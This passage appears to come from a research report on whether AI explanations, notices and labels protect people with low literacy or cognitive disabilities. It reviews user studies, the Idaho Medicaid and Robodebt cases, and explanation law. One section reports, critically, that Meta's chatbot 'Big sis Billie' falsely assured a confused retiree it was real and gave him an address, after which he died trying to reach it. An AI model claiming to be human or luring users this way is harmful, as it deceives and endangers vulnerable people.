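In Fan and colleagues' study, younger and less formally educated people distinguished less between right and wrong answers. People who had only finished high school trusted right answers less than people with a bachelor's degree did, but trusted wrong answers no more. People aged 55 to 64 trusted wrong answers most. These figures support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that younger and less formally educated people are among the most vulnerable.

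Even the narrower claim needs some caution. The researchers treated every rating as independent, although each person gave dozens, which makes differences look more certain than they are. Many of the youngest participants were probably still in college, so age and schooling are hard to separate. The oldest group had only five people, far too few to show that older adults are good at spotting misleading reasons. Everyone was fluent in English and had at least finished high school, so the experiment included few, if any, of the weakest readers.

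The experiment also can't confirm that AI experience protects people. The group that was "not familiar at all" with AI was probably one person, since it gave 38 ratings in total and each participant saw 40 questions. And contrary to what the student-records experiment would suggest, people who were slightly familiar with AI lowered their trust in wrong answers more than those who were very familiar (by 0.66 points versus 0.35).

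As in the experiment with Robin, these are only ratings, which may not match what people do. A claimant might rate a letter 5 out of 7 and still phone the office to check, or rate it 2 and still not appeal.

### Explanations or evidence?

Fact-checking is a useful test because people can compare the AI system's reasons with its evidence. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) mentions an experiment by Si and colleagues (2024) in which people who received explanations from ChatGPT were less accurate when its answer was wrong. Links to sources may work better. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources made people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones.

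*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) put the evidence on the same screen as the explanation. Each of the 208 participants judged eight claims that an AI system had labelled true or false, half of them wrongly. They could use the system's verdict or choose to do more research. Everyone could open the two documents the system had based its verdict on. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the system's uncertainty, and the third saw only the verdict and a percentage showing the system's certainty.

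| What people saw | Used a wrong verdict | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and percentage only | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 32.1% | 55% |

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment, reports that the differences in the use of wrong verdicts were not statistically significant (p = 0.307). So explanations don't always cause overreliance. Warren and colleagues suggest that the evidence helped people stay critical. This is plausible, since some participants described catching errors by comparing the evidence with the reasons. But every group saw evidence, so the experiment can't show that this was the cause.

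The explanations also made people much less likely to open all the evidence. This did no measurable harm here, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents and people could do more research with one click. A claimant who wanted to do more research might have to spend an hour on hold.

Sun also reports that people relied less on the system's advice when they said they had used the evidence. But they chose whether to use it, so the difference may arise because cautious people check more and accept less of the advice.

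One of the claims was that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. The system wrongly labelled it true, with 73% certainty. One of the two documents, from a tea company, contains the words "Yes, but not all tea bags" within a long passage about plastic in tea and its effects on health. A confident reader would probably find them, but someone who skips sections or stops at the first apparent answer could easily read only part of the passage and become surer that the system was right.

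Participants also had trouble judging the quality of the evidence because the researchers had removed the names of its sources. Some took statistics as a sign that a document was credible. All participants were native English speakers, and only about 2% had not finished high school.

The most useful finding for an organisation may be how many people looked at the evidence. In earlier studies, only 10% to 28% followed links to external sources, while almost everyone in this study opened at least one document. A benefits office that wants people to check its figures should print the wage record in the letter, not just say where to find it online.

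### When checking is easy

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people often choose to over-rely on AI after weighing the effort of checking its answer against the benefit of being right. Many explanations take about as much effort to check as doing the task alone. If they are right, an explanation that makes checking much easier should reduce overreliance.

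Five studies tested this with 731 people, who had to pick the correct exit from a maze with four possible exits. An AI system suggested an exit, usually with about 80% accuracy. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the system's route drawn on the maze. When the system was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how many wrong answers people accepted. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people who saw the route accepted fewer. The benefit disappeared when the researchers described the route in words ("left, up, right") instead of drawing it. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

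The researchers then made the mistakes obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong answer. The group had only 15 people, but the result makes it hard to argue that people will defer to a machine no matter what it shows them.

The comparison between drawn and written routes matters most for people who read with difficulty. Both contained the same information, but only the drawn one, which was easier to follow, helped. The participants were native English speakers, and checking written reasons would take even more effort for someone who reads slowly. An explanation that makes checking easy for a graduate may therefore not make it easy for a slow reader, though the studies did not test this directly.

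A maze is also unusually easy to explain, because anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall. People can't check the bank's facts this way by looking at a SHAP chart. The question about Green's Bakery is more like the maze route, since the woman only has to remember whether she worked there in May. The office could also mark any figure that had changed sharply since the previous month, much as the blue line marked the system's mistake.

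### Asking people to think first

Another approach is to prompt people to think before they accept an answer. Researchers call these prompts cognitive forcing functions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgments.

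The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 crowdworkers to look at photographs of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some versions, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In others, they first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or ask to see the suggestion.

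The prompts helped when the system was wrong. With prompts, people followed its wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% without them, and the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. But the prompts undid only part of the harm from the wrong suggestions, since people with no AI help found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions. The prompts made no significant difference to accuracy across all the questions. People did best against wrong suggestions when they used the versions they liked and trusted least.

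Buçinca and colleagues worried that the prompts might mainly help people who already enjoy hard thinking. Among those people, the share who followed the wrong choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant, but the researchers did not test whether the two falls differed. The share who found the right ingredient rose by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. The prompts may have helped both groups, though on the full task, which included choosing a replacement, only those who enjoy hard thinking improved significantly.

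*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later, less promising study of 373 people, in which three kinds of prompt failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was most marked among participants who get less enjoyment from hard thinking. The student-records experiment also gives reason for doubt. Everyone in that analysis made their own choice before seeing the AI system's suggestion, yet people without AI experience who read the texts still switched to wrong answers most of the time.

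None of this shows whether prompts would help people who find reading hardest. About 86% of the participants in the meal experiment had a college degree or were studying for one. Written prompts also give people more to read. Repeated questions can be exhausting for someone with a cognitive impairment, as they were for the man who no longer wanted to use his app.

Asking for a decision first also helps only if the person can make one. The woman with the benefit letter may not know what her payment should be, but she probably knows where she worked. An official could phone her, so that she doesn't have to read anything, and ask "Which jobs did you have in May?" before reading out what the office has on file.

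## Have notices and AI labels protected people in practice?

In the best-documented cases, notices and AI labels did little to protect people with cognitive disabilities or people living on benefits. In Idaho, a court order that stopped the state from cutting people's support protected them far better than any notice did. In Australia, the government pursued welfare recipients for false debts for more than four years. Such cases help identify where people get stuck between receiving a notice and getting a remedy. They don't show how often notices fail, because cases reach courts and newspapers when something has gone badly wrong.

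### Idaho's unexplained cuts

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for support at home for Idaho adults with developmental disabilities who qualify for care in an institution. The lawsuit *K.W. v. Armstrong* began after the state cut many of these adults' support budgets in 2011.

A fairly simple formula set the budgets. Judge Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described the process in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2012). An assessor met each participant once a year, filled in a six-page form about their needs and entered the answers into a program. The program started from a fixed amount and added or subtracted money for each answer. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75. The program subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and made other adjustments.

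In July 2011, the state's health department changed the formula. It stopped counting the need for help with mobility and cut the starting amount from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75, according to the federal appeals ruling in the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (9th Cir. 2015). The new formula also counted living situation, so budgets didn't fall by that much. But the budget of one plaintiff, K.S., fell by about a fifth, from $42,887 to $34,219.

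Twelve participants sued in January 2012, most through a guardian or another representative. Within weeks, the court restored their earlier support. By agreement, it then barred the department from reducing that support until the court approved a proper notice. The court rejected all three notices the department proposed to replace the original.

| Notice | What it contained | Why it was inadequate |
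|---|---|---|
| Sent in 2011 | The new budget, and the needs form and file review behind it | No reason for the cut |
| Proposed in 2012 | A general account of the formula, a spreadsheet and the completed needs form | No explanation of what had changed |
| Proposed in 2013 | Several factors that might have affected the budget | No indication of which factors affected this person |
| Rejected in 2016 | Boxes for the assessor to tick, with space for reasons | The assessor could tick a box for having "verified" a change without giving the evidence |

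The 2012 version is the most relevant to AI explanations because its spreadsheet, much like a feature attribution, listed how much money each factor added or removed. The department argued that participants could find the cause of a cut by comparing this year's spreadsheet with last year's. Judge Winmill tried this with K.S.'s papers. The spreadsheet showed what made up her budget, but the judge could not work out why it had fallen by $8,668.41. Her needs didn't seem to have changed. The department had changed the form, and perhaps also the amounts it allowed for things like nursing and transport, but the judge couldn't tell from the papers.

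The judge required the department's reasons to cover both changes in the person's own circumstances and changes to the formula or the rules. The department objected that this would take two more analysts, at $131,600 a year, and perhaps a new database costing millions. A former assessor estimated that listing and explaining the changes in someone's needs would take an assessor 30 minutes or less. The judge thought the department had overstated the cost.

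### Who could use the notice?

Many of the people who received the notice could not have understood even a complete explanation. In his March 2016 ruling in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho quoted Penny Klossner, who coordinated services for some of the participants. She told the court that most of her clients could not read the notice, almost none could fill in a request for a hearing, and none could prepare a case without a lot of help. Klossner's clients may not have been typical, but one of the department's managers also testified, "We don't expect people with developmental disabilities to read these notices in isolation." She expected guardians, service coordinators and planning teams to help them.

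Many participants had no such help. Almost 39% had no legal guardian or conservator, and 859 people had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them. In 2009, the department had removed the rule under which it paid coordinators to advocate for their clients. The manager told a lawyer she was not aware that the department did anything to make sure that people without family, a guardian or a willing volunteer could appeal.

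The appeal was hard. A participant had 28 days to request a hearing and then had to gather medical records and witnesses. Hearings usually took two to four hours, and the hearing officer could send a budget back for recalculation but could not change it. The department gave no reason when it turned someone down at the first stage, an informal review. Participants could look at the assessor's scoring booklet but could not use it as evidence.

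These obstacles mattered because the formula was unreliable. The department started with the records of 3,512 participants when it built the formula, but its software could use only 733 of them. One of its managers estimated that about 15% of participants might need more money than the formula gave them. When staff still reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62% of those they looked at. This suggests that people who reached a human reviewer usually had good grounds, though 62% is not the error rate for all participants, since people with good grounds were probably more likely to ask.

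Judge Winmill concluded that notice and an explanation "will mean little" if a disabled person has to appeal alone. He ordered the department to plan how every participant would have a competent helper, already committed to the task, before it confirmed any cut. In his 2012 and 2016 rulings, he examined whether the notice gave reasons but set no reading level for it, and he relied on the helper to help the person use those reasons.

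The two sides settled later in 2016. According to *About the KW Lawsuit*, the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's page for participants, the state pays and trains coordinators and support brokers to help with appeals, and keeps each person's budget at its highest level since July 2011 until a new formula is ready. When the court extended its order to everyone in the programme in 2014, the participants' lawyers estimated that this would restore more than $16 million in support (ACLU of Idaho, *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance*).

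The new formula is still not ready. The department missed a June 2022 court deadline. It later lost its chosen assessment tool because the publisher refused to let participants see the manual and stopped working with Idaho after the court ruled against secrecy. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), Judge Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the department in contempt for the delay, although he accepted that it had made serious efforts. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) describes the department as having to go "back to square one".

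Participants have had some influence over the latest attempt. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), a group of people who use the services said they wanted the court's special master, an outsider who helps carry out the settlement, to communicate in ways that people with different disabilities could follow, speak to them directly and "treat us like human beings". The two sides chose Ruby Moore, who agreed to this.

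The freeze on cuts protects people whether or not they open, read or understand a letter, but it depended on someone noticing the original cuts and suing.

### True earnings and a false debt

The Idaho letters gave no reason. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, a recipient could find that every figure about their earnings was correct and still not see the mistake. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which did not produce accurate results. The government started Robodebt in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

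Averaging means spreading a person's yearly pay evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned $26,000 from July to December and nothing from January to June, when he claimed benefits. Averaging gives him $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so he appears to have been earning while he claimed benefits, and therefore to owe money. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission wrote in The Conversation that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for people who don't work standard full-time hours, particularly students.

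If the department asked this student to confirm that he had earned $26,000 that year, he would truthfully agree, and his answer would not reveal the mistake. To spot it, he would have to know that the department had spread his pay across the year, and he might need payslips from years earlier to prove when he had earned it. Listing the recorded facts in a letter is therefore not always enough. The letter should also show how the office used them, for example: "We counted $1,000 in pay for every fortnight from January to June. Is this wrong?"

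In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the early letters left out the phone number of the helpline for these reviews and did not explain that people could ask for more time or for help from an officer. For someone who struggles to read or to use a website, a phone call may be the only practical way to respond.

The preface to the Royal Commission's report on Robodebt, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls it remarkable "how little thought was given to how it would affect welfare recipients". Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the commission, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Evidence like this shows how serious the harm was, but not how much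 more often people with low literacy or cognitive disabilities missed or misread the letters than others did.

The Commission recommended that officials consult advocacy groups when designing such programmes, to make proper provision for vulnerable people. It also suggested a national phone line for advocates, according to a copy of its recommendations released by DFAT, Australia's foreign affairs department. Like the Idaho court, the Commission gave supporters a role in protecting vulnerable people.

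Even successful appeals did little to help other people. According to Community Legal Centres Australia, a tribunal struck down the use of averaging in numerous individual cases, yet the scheme continued. It was drawing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the Commission's report. The government continued the scheme until November 2019. By then it had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports. Andrew Wilkie (2026), an Australian member of parliament, describes people who spent years trying to prove that they owed nothing.

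### "AI" in small letters

A user can believe what a chatbot tells them despite an accurate label. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, had never recovered his mental focus after a stroke in 2017. By early 2025, he had bouts of confusion and was waiting for a dementia screening. Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, that he exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character created by Meta.

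The warning "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate" appeared at the top of the chat, but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed in small type under Billie's name, but her picture had a blue check mark next to it, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic.

Wongbandue repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. The chatbot answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It also gave him a street address in New York and a door code. In March 2025, he set out with a suitcase to catch a train to New York, fell near a car park, and died of his injuries three days later.

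Nobody can know whether he read the warning or understood it. His questions show that he had doubts, which many users might not have had, but when he asked the chatbot, it gave him a false answer. A bigger label might have helped, but the chatbot's direct reply to his question would still have contradicted it. His daughter thought that if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real, he probably wouldn't have believed that a woman was waiting for him. Meta's internal rules, which were more than 200 pages long, placed no restriction on chatbots telling users they were real people.

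The label couldn't help his family either, because they found the messages only after his fall. His wife, daughter and son had all tried to keep him at home that day, and his wife had suspected a scam. When his daughter said that Billie was an AI, his wife replied, "It's a what?" She may just have been shocked, but a label that reads only "AI" requires people to know what AI is.

### Do people notice and understand AI labels?

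Experiments suggest that a label's position and wording matter, and that people who believe a label don't necessarily act differently. Most participants came from the general public.

Research on advertising supports the worry about warnings at the top of a page. For *Going Native* (2016), Wojdynski and Evans tested labels on online adverts that looked like news articles. People recognised them as adverts more often when the label was in the middle or at the bottom than when it was at the top. Chats differ from adverts, but in both, readers who start with the content can skip a label above it.

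For *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?* (2023), Epstein and colleagues asked people in five countries what kinds of content different labels described. People connected "AI generated" with content made using AI, but connected words like "manipulated" with misleading content. So "AI" may tell users how a message was made without warning them that it could be false, and Wongbandue needed to know that the woman and the apartment did not exist.

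Labels may also have little effect even when people believe them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels didn't significantly change how much the message persuaded people. Results were similar across age groups and education levels. However, the message made a reasonable argument, so the experiment can't show whether a label would help people reject a false one.

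*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment on sales calls to more than 6,000 customers of a financial company. When a chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%. A spoken disclosure is hard to miss and doesn't require reading, so it could suit people with low literacy. But customers judged the chatbot less knowledgeable after the disclosure, although it performed the same. Many seem to have reacted to the word "chatbot" rather than weighed the offer. The lost sales also give companies a commercial reason to keep their labels small.

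People in these groups have reacted to warnings in opposite ways. The Indian health workers who learned from a video that an app sometimes made mistakes still found it trustworthy, while the woman with mild cognitive impairment obeyed a pop-up she didn't fully understand. A useful way to test a chatbot label would therefore be to ask people what it implies, such as whether Billie could meet them at her door.

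### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that laws requiring disclosure usually fail, in fields from mortgages to medical consent. For a disclosure to work, lawmakers have to choose the right information, organisations have to present it well, and people have to notice, read, understand and use it. Each of these steps is difficult, and the disclosure doesn't work if any one of them fails.

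They also argue that one disclosure can contain too much to take in, and that people receive too many to pay attention to each. Many people would rather not study complicated decisions at all. Simpler wording helps less than reformers hope, because the subject is still complicated. Lawmakers nevertheless keep choosing disclosure because it looks cheap and meets little opposition, and may neglect measures that would work better.

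Some of this applies less to the woman with the benefit letter, although she still has to get through every step. She isn't comparing mortgages, and she has more reason to read a letter about her own rent money than a privacy policy.

An invented example shows how losses add up when some people drop out at each step. Suppose an AI system wrongly cuts payments to 1,000 people, and the office sends each of them an explanation. Each percentage in the table is the share of people who complete a step, out of those who completed the one before. The last column shows the results if a better explanation raises understanding from 50% to 80%.

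| Step | Share who complete it | People remaining | People remaining if 80% understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive it | 90% | 900 | 900 |
| Read or hear it | 60% | 540 | 540 |
| Understand it | 50% | 270 | 432 |
| Judge that the output is wrong | 40% | 108 | 173 |
| Act | 30% | 32 | 52 |
| Obtain a correction | 50% | 16 | 26 |

Only 1.6% of the people end up with a correction. The better explanation raises this to 2.6%, a large relative improvement, but 974 out of 1,000 people still don't get a correction. Even if everyone who read the explanation understood it, the figure would be only 3.2%. Doubling the share who act, from 30% to 60%, would also bring it to 3.2%.

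The multiplication assumes that people who newly understand the explanation are as likely as the others to complete the later steps. They might be less likely to if they also find forms and phone calls harder. But a clear explanation might make everyone better at spotting errors and more willing to act, which would increase the gain. The calculation also assumes that nobody skips a step, but someone may phone because her payment has fallen, without having read the letter.

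A supporter could improve several steps at once. If a supporter raised the rate of reading to 90%, understanding to 80%, judging to 70% and acting to 80%, about 18% of people would get a correction. These figures are also invented, but they show why help with the whole process could achieve more than a much better letter.

### Disclosures that work on someone else

Defenders of disclosure reply that it can protect people who never read it, by changing what companies do. For example, *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019) combined 60 studies and found that labelling was associated with a fall of about 64% in the artificial trans fat in products. Shoppers who can't read the labels also benefit from that change. But few of the studies measured what manufacturers did, and bad publicity about trans fat may also have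 contributed to the fall.

This reply is stronger for public information than for private letters. If an agency had to publish how often its system made mistakes, journalists and voters could press it to improve. A letter about one person's budget gives them much less evidence. Even publicity isn't always enough, since Robodebt continued for almost three years after it became notorious.

Another reply is that disclosures help advocates, who can understand more and act for many people at once. The Idaho case supports this, because the participants' lawyers used the department's own documents to show what was wrong with its notices and its formula. Under a partial settlement in 2016, participants and the public could inspect and copy the methods and data behind the budgets. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's doubts about ordinary readers apply much less to specialist lawyers.

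But the notice alone was far from enough for the lawyers, who had to question the department's staff under oath to learn how few records it had used. Judge Winmill awarded them $400,234 in fees for about four years' work. Someone without a lawyer gets little help from a spreadsheet that only a lawyer can use. A department could instead send the participant a single page with the changed amount, the reason for the change and a helper's phone number, and send the helper the full calculation.

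## What does the law require of an explanation, and for which reader?

Laws in Europe and North America require many explanations of automated decisions to be clear, but none of the rules below requires an organisation to show that the recipient understood the explanation. Depending on the rule, the intended reader may be an average person, the person the decision is about, or a disabled person with a right to accessible information. A letter can be clear enough for the average reader even if a quarter of adults can't follow it.

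| Rule | Assumed reader | Status in December 2026 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (notice of AI) | An average member of the likely audience, adjusted for vulnerable users | Applies | Public authorities, which anyone with grounds can complain to |
| US credit law | Any applicant | Applies | The applicant in court, and federal agencies |
| California's automated-decision rules | Any consumer | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 | The state privacy agency and attorney general |
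| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The person the decision is about | Applies | That person, through a data protection authority or court |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 (explanation of a decision) | The affected person | Disputable until December 2027 | Public authorities, on complaint |
| European Accessibility Act | A disabled customer who reads at level B2 | Applies | National authorities, and consumers through national procedures |
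| UN disability convention | A disabled person | Binds states that have ratified it | National courts in some countries, and a UN committee |
| Canada's accessible AI standard | People with disabilities | Voluntary | Nobody, unless government makes it binding |

### The average person

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots, voice assistants and similar systems to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. A company can skip the notice if the use of AI would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard borrowed from consumer law.

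Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) describe how a company should picture this person. The company first works out who is likely to use the system, including people it didn't have in mind, and then considers how well informed and careful an average member of that audience would be. If disabled people, older people or children are likely to use the system, the company has to expect less of the average user. It can't rely on the exception if vulnerable members of the public, including people with cognitive disabilities or low AI literacy, would find it less obvious that they were dealing with AI.

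The average-person standard therefore mainly determines whether a notice is needed. The notice must be easy to see and understand for everyone likely to encounter it, including disabled people. According to the European Commission, one prominent notice at the start will usually be enough, but companies will probably need to add reminders when users are vulnerable or may become attached to a chatbot. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it. "Big sis Billie", the chatbot that assured Thongbue Wongbandue it was real, would have failed that requirement, though he lived in New Jersey, where the Act doesn't apply.

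The guidelines are less helpful on wording. They rule out a notice such as "this system uses LLMs" because it doesn't tell users what that means for them. But one of their own plain-language examples is "You are interacting with an AI system", which, like the label on Billie's chat, relies on people knowing what AI is. A company that gives the notice doesn't have to demonstrate that anyone understood it, although it would have to demonstrate that the AI is obvious if it wanted to skip the notice.

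Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the responsible authority, which can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The guidelines are an interpretation of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice may interpret it differently. They were to apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, describes them as adopted.

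Labels on deepfakes, which fall under another part of Article 50, may have to suit a wider audience. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, under the draft guidelines anyone who publishes a deepfake should consider the people who will see it, including older people and people with low AI literacy whom it reaches indirectly, and should not assume that they are all as media-savvy as the publisher's usual readers.

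Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, have required US lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. The lender can't write only that the applicant's score was too low. The duty is the same whether a person or an AI system made the decision.

The reasons can still contain very little information. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against him. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The rule's sample form includes the reason "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Like the hurried easy-read letter, this doesn't tell the applicant what income the lender has on file. He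 can sue a lender that doesn't give proper reasons, but if the reasons are proper, he can't sue because he didn't understand them.

California's new rules, written by the state's privacy agency, come closer to what he needs. They cover significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing and jobs, in which technology replaces or largely replaces human judgment. Businesses must tell people before using the technology on them and, if asked, explain its logic in a way that lets the person understand how it used their information to produce a result about them. Their notices must be easy to read, avoid jargon and be reasonably accessible to disabled people. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

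The underlying privacy law covers businesses but not public agencies such as benefits offices. It also exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes much of what banks hold about loan applicants. Only the agency and the state's attorney general can enforce the rules on explanations, so people who receive an explanation they can't understand can complain but can't sue over it.

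Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, would require a company to give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision and a chance to correct wrong personal data, and usually to offer an appeal to a human. The information would have to be in plain language and in a format accessible to disabled people. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. Legislators postponed it in 2025, before these duties took effect, so the 2024 text shows what a state can write into law but not how well it works.

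### The person the decision is about

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the main source of explanation rights in Europe. These rights apply to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects, whether or not the system uses AI, so a simple formula like Idaho's could count. An organisation must tell people when it makes such decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". The information must be concise, intelligible and in clear and plain language. Children are the only readers the regulation singles out for special care over language.

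The word "solely" excludes many cases in which an official or a loan officer makes the final decision. But the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that exclusion in a 2023 ruling on credit scores. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, an automated score itself counts as a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what the information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, although the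 assessment had apparently found that she could not be trusted to make the monthly payments.

An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought that CK needed at least four things:

- the personal data used to calculate her score;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also thought she should get a list of scores the company had calculated under the same rule over about a year, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

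The Court of Justice of the European Union, by contrast, held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. However complicated the system, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used those data.

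The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, even well-educated people often misread such explanations. A counterfactual explanation about CK's income would also not reveal that the company had recorded the wrong address.

To find an error like that, CK would also need her data. The Court placed this under a separate part of the same article, which gives people access to the personal data an organisation holds about them. The woman with the benefit letter could use both rights if no human made the final decision about her payment. But she would have to know about them and ask, which adds a step before the six steps from notice to remedy. If she asked only for an explanation, the office might satisfy the law with a counterfactual without showing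 her the wages from the job she had left.

Her right to contest the decision is also less certain than CK's. The regulation guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest an automated decision when it rests on a contract or on consent. When a national law authorises the decision, as it often will for benefits, that law must include suitable safeguards, so the protection depends on how each country wrote its law.

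#### Did CK have to understand?

The Court's reasoning centres on the person who actually receives the explanation. It held that the explanation is meant to let her give her view and contest the decision, which she can't do effectively if she doesn't understand the reasons. On that reasoning, a letter CK can follow may not be good enough for someone with an intellectual disability.

The Court set no test of understanding, and nobody had to check what CK understood of the information she received. In 2018 guidance, Europe's data protection authorities interpreted "intelligible" as understandable to an average member of the intended audience. They advised organisations to consider the needs of vulnerable people they know to be among their customers, and suggested user panels or readability tests for those unsure whether their wording works. The suggestions are sensible, but an organisation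 that feels sure of its wording has little reason to follow them.

The judgment may help people who can't otherwise check an explanation. If a company wants to withhold information as a trade secret, it must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which examines it and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that a company must explain any gap between the result it reported and the one it used. An authority can notice such a gap much more easily than a reader who has only one letter. But the authority or court examines the information only if somebody brings a case.

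CK's experience shows how much that can take. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had broken the law, and its ruling became final. When CK asked Vienna's city authorities to enforce it, they refused because they said the company had already told her enough, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling. She went back to court in Vienna, and in 2022 the court there referred questions to the Court of Justice. More than five years after the first ruling, the Court of Justice explained the law and left the Viennese court to decide the case. Few people would fight that long over a phone contract. CK had a lawyer, and a person who finds a one-page letter hard to read would be even less likely to manage it alone.

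#### A newer right with an uncertain start

Article 86 of the AI Act applies to some of the decisions that the word "solely" excludes. It covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, which can include those where a human makes the final choice. High-risk systems include many of those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

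It is debatable whether anyone can use this right yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules on what counts as a high-risk system, and most of the duties attached to such systems, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits. Article 86 was not postponed, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But an organisation could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. An affected person could reply that the Act already lists the uses concerned, and courts may have to decide.

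The European Parliament and Council of the European Union exempted high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly. New copies of the same model are also exempt if the design stays the same. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Its wording suggests that it covers Article 86. If it does, a benefits office could use an existing system for almost four more years, and a bank could use one indefinitely, without owing people the explanation that article requires. Both would still have to follow the GDPR.

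Enforcement is also at an early stage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only a limited number of member states, including Ireland, Italy, Cyprus, Latvia and Lithuania, had officially notified the Commission of their contact points for the Act by around the end of July 2026. Someone given a poor explanation may therefore struggle to find out where to complain.

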